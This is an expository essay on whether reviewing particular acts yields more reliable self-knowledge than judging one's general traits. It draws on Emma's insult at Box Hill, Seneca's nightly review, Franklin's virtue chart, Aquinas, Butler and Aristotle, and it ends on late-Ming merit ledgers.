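# Examining particular acts as a way to reliable self-knowledge

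## What it means to know oneself through acts or through traits

Act-level self-examination means reviewing one particular thing one did, said or left undone, along with its circumstances and one's reasons, to learn something about oneself. Trait-level self-description means judging what one is like in general, as in "I am patient". Moral philosophers have long disagreed about which gives more reliable self-knowledge, and psychologists have since studied parts of the question empirically. One scene from a novel contains most of the ideas needed to explain the disagreement.

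### The insult at Box Hill

In Jane Austen's *Emma*, Emma Woodhouse, a clever young woman whose neighbours mostly defer to her, joins an outing to Box Hill. Frank Churchill, who is flirting with her, announces that Emma requires everyone present to say one very clever thing, two moderately clever things or three very dull ones. Miss Bates, a poor and talkative woman who has known Emma since infancy, cheerfully says she will manage three dull things as soon as she opens her mouth. Emma replies that there may be a difficulty, since Miss Bates will be limited to three at once. Miss Bates takes a moment to understand, blushes, and tells their neighbour Mr. Knightley that she must be very disagreeable, or Emma would not have said such a thing to an old friend.

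Mr. Knightley confronts Emma by the carriage. She first answers that nobody could have helped it, that it was not so very bad, and that Miss Bates probably did not understand. He tells her that Miss Bates understood perfectly and has talked of it since. He also reminds her that Miss Bates is poor and likely to become poorer, that Miss Bates's niece was listening, and that some of the others will take their cue from Emma. Emma goes home in tears. That evening she thinks further back and admits to herself that she has often failed Miss Bates, more in thought than in action. She also comforts herself that nobody could call her unfeeling towards her father. The next morning she visits Miss Bates.

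Emma has four things to learn here. The first is what she said, to whom, and with what effect, and Mr. Knightley has to tell her the effect. The second is why she said it, and Austen gives more than one answer. Emma says the joke was irresistible. Mr. Knightley blames "thoughtless spirits, and the pride of the moment". The narrator has said earlier that Emma was gay that day because she was disappointed, having expected to enjoy herself more. In the carriage Emma asks herself how she could have been so cruel, and does not answer. The third is what she tends to do, and in particular whether she has slighted Miss Bates before. The fourth is what she is like, and whether "unfeeling" is the right word for her, given how she treats her father.

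An act is one particular thing a person did, said or omitted. Emma's joke is an act, and so is her driving away without a word to Mr. Knightley. A motive is the consideration or desire that moved the person to act, which may not be the one she would give if asked. A trait is a lasting disposition to act, feel and choose in a certain way, and virtues and vices are traits. We can't call a tendency to tease Miss Bates a trait in this sense until we know what feelings and choices go with it.

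The philosopher Karen Stohr (2020), in *Self-Knowledge*, uses the novel to argue for the value of reflection. She discusses Box Hill briefly, and is impressed that Emma accepts an unwelcome judgement as fair when she might have refused even to imagine that she had been cruel. This acceptance lets Emma apologise and make amends. Stohr pays more attention to an earlier mistake, when Emma persuaded herself that the vicar, Mr. Elton, was in love with her friend Harriet, and discovered otherwise when he proposed to Emma. Emma thinks of herself as an excellent judge of people, and on Stohr's reading her investment in being right led her to explain away every sign that she was wrong. Her flattering view of her own traits thus helped to hide the facts from her, until going back over particular remarks and incidents helped her to see them. But she also needed to learn something general about herself,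 that she knows much less about other people's wishes than she supposes. Stohr thinks reflection can teach this kind of lesson, because it helps people recognise patterns in their own behaviour that they would otherwise miss.

Emma's case is weak evidence about real people, because Austen decided that her reflection would succeed. Stohr herself grants that reflection can turn into rumination, that it can make people surer of their errors, and that people often invent reasons for their actions only afterward. The case helps show what there is to know about oneself, but not how often people come to know it.

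### Why character is more than a record of behaviour

The claim that an act might fail to reveal a trait comes mainly from virtue ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), virtue ethics is one of the three major approaches in normative ethics. It treats moral character as fundamental, while deontology starts from duties and rules and consequentialism starts from outcomes. If someone plainly needs help, a utilitarian will point to the good that helping would do, a deontologist to a rule that requires it, and a virtue ethicist to the fact that helping would be charitable or benevolent.

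The argument against equating character with conduct goes back to Plato. In the *Republic*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* recounts, Cephalus suggests that justice means returning what one has borrowed. Socrates replies with the case of a borrowed sword whose owner has since gone mad. A just person would see that returning it would be foolish and dangerous. Justice therefore cannot be defined by a list of outward actions, because the same action can be right in one situation and wrong in another. The Greek moralists concluded that a virtuous trait has a behavioural side (doing certain kinds of action) and a psychological side (having the right motives, aims, concerns and perspective). Aristotle included the psychological side in his conditions for acting virtuously.

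Modern virtue ethicists consider both acts and traits. In their view, someone who deals honestly only for fear of exposure lacks the virtue of honesty, though a complete record of her transactions might never show it. An honest person also prefers honest friends, dislikes stories of successful trickery, and feels distress when people close to her cheat. Because a virtue involves so many kinds of response, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on virtue ethics calls it reckless to credit someone with one after seeing her do a single thing, or even several things that are much alike, particularly if we don't know why she did them.

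That warning combines the worry that one act, or ten acts of the same sort, may be too narrow a sample with the worry that an observer may not know the reasons behind them. The first applies to Emma's view of herself as much as to anyone else's view of her. The second seems less serious in her own case because the reasons were hers, but experiments on confabulation (sincerely giving a reason for one's act that did not produce it) suggest that she may not know them either.

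The entry adds that people have virtues in degrees and with blind spots. A person may be kind in most situations, including hard ones, and still be less than kind to strangers with the wrong accent. This fits Emma rather well, since she is devoted to her father but scornful of a poor and tedious neighbour. Either a yes or a no to "Am I kind?" would mislead her. A description of a trait has to include the situations where it fails, and it is hard to see how she could identify them without thinking about particular occasions.

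### Trivial and substantial self-knowledge

In philosophy, however, "self-knowledge" usually means knowledge of one's own mental states: what one is feeling, thinking, believing or wanting, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003). Most philosophers hold that people have privileged access to these states, a way of knowing about oneself that no outside observer with the same evidence has.

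Quassim Cassam thinks this focus leaves out what most people care about. In *Knowing Yourself*, a chapter of his book *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014), he contrasts trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that you believe you are wearing socks, with substantial self-knowledge, which includes knowledge of one's character, values, emotions and abilities. Brie Gertler explains in *Critical notice of Quassim Cassam, Self-Knowledge for Humans* that Cassam lists ten characteristics, and the more of them a piece of self-knowledge has, the more substantial it is. Nine concern how people come to know and how they go wrong: substantial self-knowledge is fallible, open to correction and indirect, it takes effort, and a person's picture of herself can get in its way. The remaining one is that it matters practically or morally.

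Knowledge of one's own acts can fall anywhere along this range. Emma easily remembers what she said to Miss Bates. Knowing what effect her words had, and why she said them, has most of Cassam's marks of substantial self-knowledge. She misjudged the effect, her good opinion of herself made it harder for her to see this, and someone else had to correct her. Examining one's acts is therefore not necessarily easier than describing one's traits.

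Cassam's inferentialism holds that people infer substantial self-knowledge from evidence, with the help of some understanding, perhaps only implicit, of what would count as evidence for what. In his example, a fastidious man called Woody pictures his teenage children's bedrooms and feels dismay and irritation. He remembers leaving his desk untidy yesterday and feels the same, along with a desire to put it right. He catches himself thinking that if you want something done properly you must do it yourself. From these thoughts and feelings he concludes that he cares about tidiness and attention to detail. Before he can conclude that he is fastidious, he has to ask whether he cares enough to count as fastidious, or whether he has an obsessive compulsive disorder. Cassam calls this knowledge doubly inferential. Gertler counts three steps, because Woody must also interpret what he feels as dismay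 at a mess.

Cassam rejects the simpler view that people know their own characters only by watching their behaviour. He treats behaviour as a supplement to other evidence. Woody's filing and labelling would look the same if he did it out of fear of his boss. Woody relies on evidence, as his friends do, but he has some advantage over them because they can go only on what he says and does, whereas he can also consult what bothers him.

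Gertler doubts that the advantage is worth much for knowing one's character. She accepts that vividly imagining a situation and noticing how it feels can sometimes reveal a hidden motive, and cites experiments by Schultheiss and Brunstein in support. But she argues that deep-seated traits are largely unconscious, and that a person often understands them better by setting her feelings aside and looking at her past behaviour, or even at information about her peers. Cassam also admits behavioural evidence, so the two disagree about how much weight each kind of evidence should get, and Gertler is right that experiments will have to settle it. Their exchange also makes it harder to draw a simple contrast between acts and traits. On Cassam's view a person judges her traits from particulars, but many of those particulars are flashes of irritation or scorn that never became acts. By her own account,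 most of Emma's failings towards Miss Bates were of this kind.

### Two parts of reliability

Self-judgements can be reliable in the sense that they track conduct or in the sense that they are free of bias, and they can have one quality without the other. Tracking is how well self-judgements follow real differences in conduct. Researchers usually measure it by a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of figures rise and fall exactly in step and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. Bias is how far self-judgements lie above or below the truth on average, for instance in a flattering direction.

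Suppose a woman rates her patience every evening on a scale from 0 to 10, and we can compare her ratings with the true figures.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True patience | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Her rating | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

She ranks her days perfectly, so her tracking is 1, but she overrates every one of them, and her bias is +2. She will correctly pick Monday as the day that calls for an apology, but she will overestimate how patient she is in general, and she can't detect that error from her own ratings. If she had written down 8, 6, 5, 4 and 2 instead, her average would have been exactly right and her tracking would have been −1. She would have judged her general patience accurately while being wrong about which days were the bad ones.

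It also matters whether self-ratings are compared across one person's days or across different people. Suppose the woman has a sister whose actual patience averages 6 and who rates herself at 6. The sister is more patient, but their self-ratings of 7 and 6 put them in the wrong order, even though each woman ranks her own days correctly. Bias can distort a ranking of people when it varies from person to person, but not when everyone shares it equally. In Stohr's example, good and bad singers are both likely to believe that they sing well, so the belief is little help in telling which kind a singer is. A study that reports only a correlation, or only an average error, therefore covers only half of the question about reliability.

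### Three claims and three positions

Arguments for examining one's acts tend to conflate three claims. The first is that a person learns more about her traits from examining particular acts than from reflecting generally on her character. The second is that knowing what one did, and why, is itself self-knowledge worth having, whatever it reveals about one's character. The third is that people who examine their acts become better.

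Any of these claims can be true without the others. Suppose Emma's joke was a lapse that revealed nothing lasting about her. She would still have needed to know that the joke had hurt Miss Bates, because she owed her an apology, so the claim about value could be true while the claim about evidence was false. Or suppose that "brutal", Emma's word for herself in the carriage, is too harsh. The exaggeration might still do her good, and she would then improve through a false belief. Accurate self-knowledge can also leave a person no better. Gertler observes that someone may know he is unkind and celebrate it, which is at least as bad as valuing kindness and wrongly believing oneself kind.

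Philosophers also disagree about whether self-knowledge is worth having for its own sake. According to Gertler, Cassam holds that any value it has comes from what it makes possible. For example, a man who realises that he is timid might take a course in assertiveness. A generous person can live generously without thinking of himself as generous. Eric Schwitzgebel defends the opposite view in *The Intrinsic Value of Self-Knowledge* (2015). This disagreement bears on why anyone should want to know her acts or her traits, but it does not settle which she can know more reliably. That depends mostly on the claim about evidence.

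There are three competing views of how a person should seek self-knowledge. On the first, she learns what she is like most reliably by examining particular acts one at a time, with their circumstances and reasons, before making any general judgment about herself. Many virtue ethicists object that an act does not show the character behind it, because people do the same thing from very different motives and dispositions. They conclude that self-knowledge must ultimately be knowledge of lasting traits. Others distrust both kinds of self-scrutiny and think a person sees herself more accurately by paying attention to other people.

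## The case for examining particular acts

People regularly reviewed their own acts one by one long before anyone argued that this was a reliable way to know oneself. The practices differ in how much a person examines at once, which affects what they can learn.

### Seneca's nightly review

The Roman Stoic Seneca describes his own practice of self-examination near the end of *On Anger*. He begins with the philosopher Sextius, who used to ask himself at bedtime which bad habit he had cured that day, which vice he had checked, and in what respect he was better. These questions are about traits, or at least progress in them, whereas Seneca examines particular acts. Once the lamp is out and his wife, who knows his habit, has stopped talking, he goes over everything he has said and done that day. He describes this as a trial in which he pleads the case, hears it, and then receives the praise or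 the reprimand.

He gives two examples. In a dispute he spoke too contentiously, so in future he should not argue with ignorant people, because those who have never been taught do not want to learn. He also reprimanded a man more freely than he should have, and offended him without improving him. Next time he should consider both whether what he says is true and whether the other person can bear to hear it.

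The next chapter continues in the second person, so it can be read either as more of the review or as advice to Novatus. If somebody made jokes at your expense over dinner, Seneca advises avoiding low company, since people who lack modesty when sober have even less after drinking. If you flew into a rage with a rich man's porter for turning your friend away, he advises stepping back and smiling, since you would not be angry with a chained dog. If you got a poor place at table and resented the host, the other guests and the man seated above you, Seneca replies that a cushion can't give you honour or take it away. If you looked coldly at someone who thought little of your talents, he points out that by that rule the poet Ennius would have hated you, because you do not care for his verse.

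In each of these cases, Seneca judges what he did and tells himself how to act the next time something similar happens. He does not conclude that he is a quarrelsome or touchy man. Early in the treatise he distinguishes anger from irascibility, just as a drunken man differs from a drunkard or a frightened man from a coward. An angry man need not be irascible, and an irascible man is sometimes calm. Seneca therefore knew the difference between an act and a trait, and he did not try to infer his traits from a single night's review. The review, as he describes it, mainly supports the claims that knowing one's acts is valuable in itself and that examining them makes people better. To learn about his traits he would have to compare one night with another, and he does not mention doing so.

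Seneca pardons himself so that he can be honest about his mistakes. He says that he hides nothing from himself and leaves nothing out, because he has no reason to fear his mistakes when he can pardon them this once and tell himself not to repeat them. A person who expected harsh judgment every night would have a motive to forget his mistakes or remember them more kindly, and the pardon removes that motive. Seneca still expects the nightly examination to restrain his anger during the day, because he thinks anger grows milder in someone who must judge himself every evening. He doesn't consider whether the examination will keep deterring him if it always ends in a pardon.

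The trial is also less impartial than it sounds. Seneca admits that he was contentious, but concludes that the other man was ignorant. He admits that he reprimanded someone too freely, but concludes that some people cannot bear the truth, which assumes that he had been telling it. Both conclusions may be correct. But the other men might have described the incidents differently, and Seneca does not hear their accounts when he reviews his day alone in his dark bedroom.

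### Smaller questions

A whole day is a lot to remember, and a person can leave out the episode that matters without noticing. Other practices require less recall. Zengzi, a disciple of Confucius who lived from about 505 to 436 BCE, examined himself every day on three points. Eno (2015), in *The Analects of Confucius*, translates them as whether he has been loyal in planning for others, whether he has been trustworthy in the company of friends, and whether he has practised what his teachers passed on to him. Eno explains that loyalty here means taking other people's interests as central in one's conduct, and that trustworthiness means standing by one's word or, more deeply, being someone on whom others can depend. The Chinese text in Stanford's *LÚN YŬ 論語 THE ANALECTS* has the word for "not" in every question, so Zengzi is asking where he has failed. He uses trait words but ties each to a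 kind of occasion, so that asking whether he is loyal means asking about the plans he made for somebody that day.

In *The Spiritual Exercises* (1914 translation), Ignatius of Loyola, the sixteenth-century founder of the Jesuits, describes a "particular examen", in which a person examines one sin or defect at a time. When she gets up, she resolves to guard against it. After the midday meal she goes back over the morning hour by hour, counts how often she fell into it, and puts that many dots on a line. After supper she does the same for the rest of the day on a second line. She then compares the second line with the first, today with yesterday, and this week with last week. Each time she commits the fault, she also puts her hand to her breast, which she can do in company without anyone noticing. Ignatius means this gesture to express grief, but it should also help her count, since she marks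 each fault as it happens instead of having to recall it later. His general examen covers thoughts, words and acts of every kind and prepares the person for confession.

Ignatius's lines of dots show how often a fault occurs, which Seneca's review does not. Someone who records losing her temper nine times this week and eleven times last week knows something about a tendency, as well as about twenty separate occasions. But she has to choose in advance which fault to count, and she learns nothing about the others.

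*Benjamin Franklin His Autobiography 1706-1757* describes the plan Franklin formed as a young printer in Philadelphia to live without committing any fault at any time. He soon found that while he was guarding against one fault, another would surprise him. He also noticed that moralists meant different things by the same virtue. Some limited temperance to food and drink, while others extended it to every appetite, even avarice and ambition. He decided to use more names with fewer ideas attached to each, and gave every virtue a short precept. The precept for temperance was "Eat not to dullness; drink not to elevation," which a person can apply to a particular meal.

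He ruled a page with seven columns for the days and thirteen lines for the virtues, and every evening he put a black spot against each virtue for each fault he had committed. He gave strict attention to one virtue a week and left the rest to chance, though he still marked them, so that a full course took thirteen weeks. The specimen page in the autobiography is for Temperance week. It has no spots on the line for Temperance, four for Silence and seven for Order. (Moralists in Ming China kept comparable ledgers of good and bad deeds.)

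Franklin reports that he was surprised to find himself "so much fuller of faults than I had imagined", and that he had the satisfaction of seeing them diminish. His surprise is the closest these practices come to evidence about bias. When he counted his acts, his general estimate of himself turned out to be too flattering. But this is one man's account, written in 1784, about fifty years later. His standard had probably risen too, since anyone who starts to count each trifling remark as a fault against Silence will find faults where he saw none before. The later decline could reflect better conduct or less strict marking, and he could not tell which from the chart alone.

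Franklin's chart also missed a fault. His first list had only twelve virtues, and although he examined himself every evening, he had no line for pride. A Quaker friend told him that people generally thought him proud, and that he was overbearing and rather insolent in discussion, and convinced him by mentioning several instances. Franklin then added Humility as the thirteenth virtue.

### Knowing a disposition through its acts

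The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argues in his *Summa Theologiae* that people can know their habits only through their acts. The argument appears in the part headed *How the intellectual soul knows itself and all within itself*. By a "habit" he means a settled disposition, such as chastity, justice or a command of grammar, and not merely something a person does often.

1. We can know a thing only in so far as it is actual. The eye sees what is actually coloured, and does not see what could become coloured.
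2. A habit lies between a bare capacity and a full act.
3. A habit therefore falls short of being fully actual, and to that extent we cannot know it just by inspecting it.
4. So we can know a habit only through the acts that come from it.

One can accept the conclusion without the medieval metaphysics. A woman who speaks Portuguese still has the ability when she is silent or asleep, but she has nothing to observe until she speaks or forms a sentence in her head. Bravery and patience seem to be similar. Seneca had already drawn the practical consequence in *Minor Dialogues, Together With the Dialogue on Clemency*, where he writes that a man who has never met with misfortune does not know his own powers, and neither does anyone else, because we judge a pilot in a storm and a soldier in a battle. He says he has heard his reader console other people, but misfortune would have shown whether the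 reader could console himself. On this view, someone who has never been in danger is guessing when she calls herself brave or a coward.

In an earlier work, *De veritate*, Aquinas adds that I must know what a habit is before I can know that I have it: "I cannot know that I have chastity unless I know what chastity is." By contrast, he says, many people know that they have a soul without knowing what a soul is. The difference arises because a habit is by its nature the source of a certain kind of act. A person who doesn't know which acts chastity produces can't recognise her own acts as signs of it.

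Franklin's missing line shows what happens when this condition fails. On many evenings when he sat down with his chart, he had presumably been overbearing that day and remembered the conversations well, but he was not looking for pride and did not count them as instances of it. A person who examines her acts therefore needs the general idea of a trait before she can collect evidence for it. But Aquinas rules out inferring from the idea alone that she has the trait.

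Aquinas's notion of an act also includes more than outward behaviour. He answers the objection that faith cannot be seen in what people do by saying that the believer perceives it through an inner act, because no one knows that he has faith unless he knows that he believes. He also accepts Aristotle's view that the pleasure a person takes in an act is a sign of the habit behind it. A passage elsewhere in the *Analects* similarly advises judging other people by the means they use, the sources of their conduct, and what gives them comfort. On this reading, Aquinas agrees with Cassam that some of the particulars a person goes by are feelings that nobody else could have seen. He still allows exceptions, such as charity, the love of God that comes by grace. A person cannot be certain that she has it, because its acts resemble those of natural love.

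Aquinas's argument supports the claim about evidence. It doesn't directly address whether knowing one's acts is valuable in itself, or whether examining them makes anyone better. Gertler's suggestion that a person can learn about her character from information about her peers casts some doubt on the word "only", although that information also comes from acts, those of other people. A more serious difficulty is that someone who says "I am patient" without thinking of any occasion may already be relying on acts. Her impression may have formed over thousands of occasions that she no longer remembers separately. Aquinas gives good reason to think that knowledge of a trait has to begin with acts, but the case for examining particular acts also depends on something he does not show, that deliberately reviewing a few of them is better than consulting the impression left by years of them.

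### Self-deception and vague faults

The eighteenth-century English clergyman Joseph Butler gives a reason to distrust such impressions in his sermon *Upon Self-Deceit*. It discusses King David, who slept with Bathsheba and then arranged the death of her husband, Uriah. The prophet Nathan tells David about a rich man who had flocks but took a poor man's only lamb to feed a guest. David is furious and says that the man must die. Nathan answers that David is the rich man. Butler estimates that nearly a year had passed since the crimes, and he finds no sign in the story that David had felt any remorse since then.

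His argument about where self-deceit has most room has four steps.

1. People are partial to themselves, and this partiality affects their understanding as well as their feelings.
2. Some wrongs are definite acts, such as murder, adultery and theft. Others consist in a general temper and course of action, or in neglecting a duty such as charity, which has no fixed limits.
3. Where nobody can say exactly at what point a wrong begins, each person has to decide for himself whether he has reached it.
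4. So people have much more room to deceive themselves about their general temper than about definite acts.

Butler's example is oppression. He thinks no word in the language expresses a more detestable wickedness, but no one can say exactly where insisting on one's strict rights ends and oppression starts. Because the boundary is unclear, a harsh person can always defend himself by asking which commandment he has broken.

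Butler is comparing kinds of wrongdoing here, not ways of examining oneself. Oppression also consists of particular acts, and it is often unclear whether an act counts as oppressive. A landlord who refused to let a tenant pay a week late could argue that he was within reason. Butler's point therefore supports examining particular acts only if we add that doing so leaves less room for self-deception, even when the fault is vague. This seems at least partly right. If the landlord asks himself "Am I a hard man?", he can choose which facts to think about as well as how to judge them. If he asks himself about refusing the tenant, he still has to judge the refusal, but he can't think instead about the time he mended somebody's roof for free. Psychologists have since tested a related idea by comparing how people rate themselves on vague trait words and on specific ones.

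Butler also has evidence from the way people avoid particulars. He compares the self-deceiver to a spendthrift who knows in a general way that his accounts are bad, so never looks at them, and is ruined sooner than he expected. People who sense that something is wrong with their conduct likewise "will not go over particulars, or look deeper, lest they should find more amiss". They would have less reason to avoid the particulars if these were as easy to explain away as the general charge.

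Butler also makes an observation about accusing others that applies to self-accusation. People are often honest in most matters but dishonest where some favourite passion is involved. If a critic condemns such a man's whole character as false, the man knows the charge is untrue as a whole and assumes that no part of it is true. Butler calls this one of the main things that confirm people in self-deceit. Emma does something similar on the evening after Box Hill, when she comforts herself that nobody could call her unfeeling towards her father. This answers the general charge of being unfeeling, but it has no bearing on what she said to Miss Bates.

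Butler sees that David's own case is awkward for the argument. Adultery and murder are definite acts, yet David still deceived himself. Butler reasons that David could not have been deceived about the crimes themselves and must have found excuses in the circumstances, though the story does not give them. Butler also says that the self-deceit did not extend to David's general character, which had plenty of compassion in it. David would therefore have been roughly right to describe himself as compassionate, but he could not see a particular act properly. It is harder to deny having done a definite act, but there may still be a good deal of room to excuse it.

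For this reason Butler suggests that a man reviewing his acts imagine an enemy who knows him well and wants to defame him, and ask what that enemy would fix on and what the world would be readiest to believe. Butler thinks almost anyone can answer at once and will then know which part of his conduct to examine, whether or not he turns out to be guilty. The man should also judge what he did as if someone else had done it, and imagine himself as the person he did it to. Nathan's parable made David do the first of these before he knew that he was judging himself. Butler admits that people can apply this rule dishonestly too.

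His argument supports the claim about evidence only with regard to bias. If it is sound, people who examine particular acts should flatter themselves less than people who describe their character. They might still be no better at judging which of their traits are stronger, or how they compare with other people.

### Witnesses, apologies and corrections

An act happens at a particular time and place, and other people often witness it or are affected by it, whereas a trait is a tendency that may take years to become apparent. Much of the everyday case for examining acts rests on this difference, although the difference supports more than one conclusion.

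People who saw an act or felt its effects can contradict the agent's account of it, which makes the account more likely to be corrected. Mr. Knightley could tell Emma that Miss Bates had understood the joke, because he had heard her talk of it. Witnesses can also describe traits, and Franklin's friend began by telling him that people generally thought him proud. But Franklin says the instances convinced him. He could check them against his own memory, which he could hardly have done with a general reputation.

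The practices make surprisingly little use of witnesses. Seneca's wife stays silent while he reviews his day. Ignatius says that a guide should not want to ask about the private thoughts or sins of the person doing the exercises, so no one else checks her count of dots. Franklin marked his spots alone, and his friend criticized him outside the system. Other people can check a person's account of her acts, but she gains nothing from this if she reviews them in private every night and never asks someone who was there.

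A second conclusion is that knowing one's acts has value whatever they reveal about character. Emma owes Miss Bates an apology for that remark in particular. If she apologised only for being someone who is sometimes unfeeling, Miss Bates could fairly wonder whether Emma remembered the remark at all. This conclusion seems to be the most secure part of the case, because it doesn't depend on how acts and traits are related.

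Acts are also easier to correct than traits, which supports the claim that self-examination makes people better. Seneca can resolve to consider, before his next reprimand, whether the man can bear it, but resolving to "be less irascible" gives him no such starting point. The evidence that people improve in this way is thin, and much of it again comes from Franklin. He thought the attempt had made him a better and happier man than he would otherwise have been, though he fell far short of perfection. He also let it lapse, going from several courses a year to one, then to one in several years, and finally to none, though he still carried the little book. He made so little progress with Order that he called himself incorrigible.

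To practice humility, Franklin stopped contradicting people directly and gave up words such as "certainly" and "undoubtedly". This was a strain at first, but it became so easy that he believed nobody had heard a dogmatic expression from him in fifty years. People also accepted his proposals more readily. Yet he says that he could not boast of much success in acquiring real humility, though he had a good deal of success with its appearance. By his own account, then, he could have gone years without marking a fault against Humility in his notebook and still been proud.

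## The case that an act does not show the character behind it

By his own account, Franklin learned to speak humbly without becoming humble. Aristotle also distinguishes acts from character. In Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that people become just by doing just acts, then raises a difficulty: anyone who does just acts seems to be just already. He replies that a person can do a just act without doing it as a just person would. Similarly, a child who spells a word correctly by luck, or because someone whispered it to her, does not yet know how to spell.

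### The same act in four people

For Aristotle, an agent acts virtuously only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and settled character. An act that fails any of these conditions can look the same from outside as one that meets them all.

Suppose a cashier gives each of four customers an extra ten-pound note in change, and all four hand it back. Anna does so by accident, because the note is folded inside a receipt she is returning. Beth notices the mistake but returns the money only because the manager is watching. Carol returns it because it isn't hers, but she has just had good news and would have kept it on an ordinary day. Dora returns it because it isn't hers, and would do so on any day. A security camera would record four identical acts, but only Dora meets all three conditions.

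If the women reviewed the incident that evening, some would discover what was missing much more easily than others. Anna need only remember that she never saw the note. Beth can find out too, if she is candid about the manager. Carol could study the moment as closely as she liked and still not see what was missing, because that depends on how she acts on other days. Aristotle says that knowledge counts for little in having a virtue, while choice and firmness count for everything. So even the most careful review of a single act leaves out firmness, which he thinks essential.

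In Book III Aristotle makes the same point about courage. Citizens may stand their ground in battle because the law punishes deserters and the city honours brave men. Professional soldiers stand because experience has taught them which alarms are false, and they are the first to run when the danger is too great. Other men stand only because they don't know what they are facing. His example is some Argives who met a force of Spartans, took them for men from Sicyon, and fled when they realised their mistake.

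He still thinks some acts reveal more about character than others. Staying calm in a sudden alarm, he says, shows more courage than staying calm in a danger one foresaw, because a person can reason herself into facing what she expects but has only her character to rely on when she is surprised. By that standard, Emma's joke, which she made on the spot, is better evidence about her than her visit the next morning, which followed a night's reflection.

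Aristotle's account is also a problem for anyone who judges character by counting acts. He places each virtue between an excess and a deficiency, and the right point between them depends on the situation. "Anyone can get angry – that is easy," he writes, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral character. The hard part is to judge whom to be angry with, how angry to be, when, for what purpose and how to show it. A good-tempered person ought to be angry about injustice, and never getting angry is also a fault. If a good-tempered person used Ignatius's dots to count how often she got angry, she would record her justified anger as lapses.

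### Whether she minded

Aristotle offers a remedy in II.3, which is to treat the pleasure or pain that accompanies a person's acts as a sign of her state of character. Someone who abstains from bodily pleasures is temperate if she enjoys abstaining and self-indulgent if she resents it. Someone who faces danger is brave if she does so gladly, or at least without distress, and a coward if it distresses her.

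The sign works because, in his view, a virtuous person's feelings agree with her correct reasoning about what to do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A continent person reasons just as well and does the right thing, but has to struggle against her feelings. Two women may both refuse a third glass of wine, one because she has had enough and the other despite still wanting it. Their friends may not notice the difference, but each woman can tell whether she had to struggle.

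Aristotle's sign is better understood as a refinement of examining acts than as a switch to examining feelings, because the pleasure or pain is as particular as the act and occurs on the same occasion. A person who uses the sign also considers whether each act pleased or pained her, and she does not need to form an opinion of her character first. Seneca could have added this to his nightly review without changing anything else, by asking whether he had enjoyed reprimanding that man.

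The pleasure a person takes in an act is not always a clear sign of her character. Franklin's modest speech became easy with practice, which sounds like the change Aristotle had in mind, but he may have enjoyed getting his way rather than being modest, since people accepted his proposals more readily. In that case his pleasure was a sign of something other than humility. To judge her character by her pleasure, a person has to know what pleased her, and that may be no easier to know than her motive.

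Pain is ambiguous evidence of character too. Aristotle admits in III.9 that courage often hurts, and that a good man will be more distressed at the prospect of death because he has more to lose. "Virtues and Vices", an essay by the philosopher Philippa Foot, makes a related distinction. Someone who finds it hard not to steal because she is poor may show great honesty by resisting, since the difficulty comes from her circumstances. But if she finds it hard because other people's property always tempts her, the difficulty shows that her honesty is incomplete. The struggle might feel much the same in both cases, so to interpret it she needs to know her circumstances, and probably how she has felt in other situations.

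Carol's case also remains unsolved. She was cheerful, so she probably gave the money back gladly, and judging by that gladness would give her the wrong idea of what she does on other days. Whether someone takes pleasure in an act can reveal a conflict that the outward act hides, but pleasure on one occasion can't show that a state of character is firm.

Aristotle also thinks that bad people avoid this sort of examination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that they seek company to forget their own actions and are at odds with themselves even when they look single-minded. If he is right, the people who would learn most from asking how they felt about what they did are the least likely to ask, much as Butler's spendthrift avoids his accounts.

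### Two loves that feel alike

Aquinas accepted Aristotle's sign for other dispositions, but thought it failed for charity. In *De veritate* he considers the objection that people recognise other virtues by the pleasure they take in exercising them, and so should recognise charity the same way. He replies that a disposition the person acquired for herself could cause the same pleasure. Another objection is that justice makes just acts easy and unjust ones hard, and that anyone can notice this ease in herself. Aquinas allows that a similar inclination is some evidence of charity, but not enough. A person can be certain that she loves her brother and still not know whether her love is charity, because she cannot perceive any difference between natural love and the love God gives.

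He reasons that nobody can recognise a disposition without knowing what it aims at. Charity aims at union with God, whom no one can comprehend, so she can't tell from the love she feels whether it has achieved that union.

She has to rely on probable signs. In *De veritate* Aquinas mentions being ready to undertake spiritual works and hating evil in a way that makes a difference. In *Whether a Man can know that He has Grace*, an article of the *Summa Theologiae*, he adds delighting in God, not loving the world, and not being aware of any mortal sin. He calls such knowledge conjectural and imperfect. He points out that St Paul was aware of nothing against himself but did not think this acquitted him. Only a revelation from God could make anyone certain.

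This argument does not extend to character in general, because it depends on charity having an object that people cannot comprehend, and Aquinas does not say this of temperance or justice. With ordinary motives, a further act can often help to distinguish between two motives that would each explain the first. Suppose a man visits his rich aunt every Sunday and enjoys going. He may be fond of her, or he may want to inherit her house. If he finds out that she has willed the house to someone else, and he still visits every Sunday and enjoys it, he has some evidence that he is fond of her. No such test would be decisive for charity, because natural love could produce any sign he might look for.

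Aquinas also thinks that people can know their sins in a way they cannot know that they have grace, because a sinner turns towards some changeable good and knows what that is. A person who examines herself can therefore be certain that she has sinned, but never that she is free of sin. In *De veritate*, he says it is generally better for people not to know that they have charity, because uncertainty keeps them careful and humble.

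### Scoring good deeds in late Ming China

In sixteenth- and seventeenth-century China, many people kept a numerical account of their merits. Brokaw's *The Ledgers of Merit and Demerit* describes books that listed good and bad deeds, each worth a set number of points, and offered the hope of divine reward to anyone who earned enough. Taoists and Buddhists had used them since the twelfth century as guides to salvation. By the sixteenth century, educated men were also using them in the hope of passing the civil service examinations.

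Yuan Huang (1533–1606), a Confucian official and lay Buddhist, taught that anyone could change his fortune in this life by keeping such a ledger and acting well. But Yuan did not think the deeds were enough, as Sjøstedt (2015) shows in *Cultivating Confucian Virtues Through Buddhist Meditation*. He held that a good deed done in the hope of reward would earn little or nothing. A person had to act without self-centred calculation, a state Yuan called "no-mind", and Sjøstedt argues that Yuan prescribed meditation largely to produce it.

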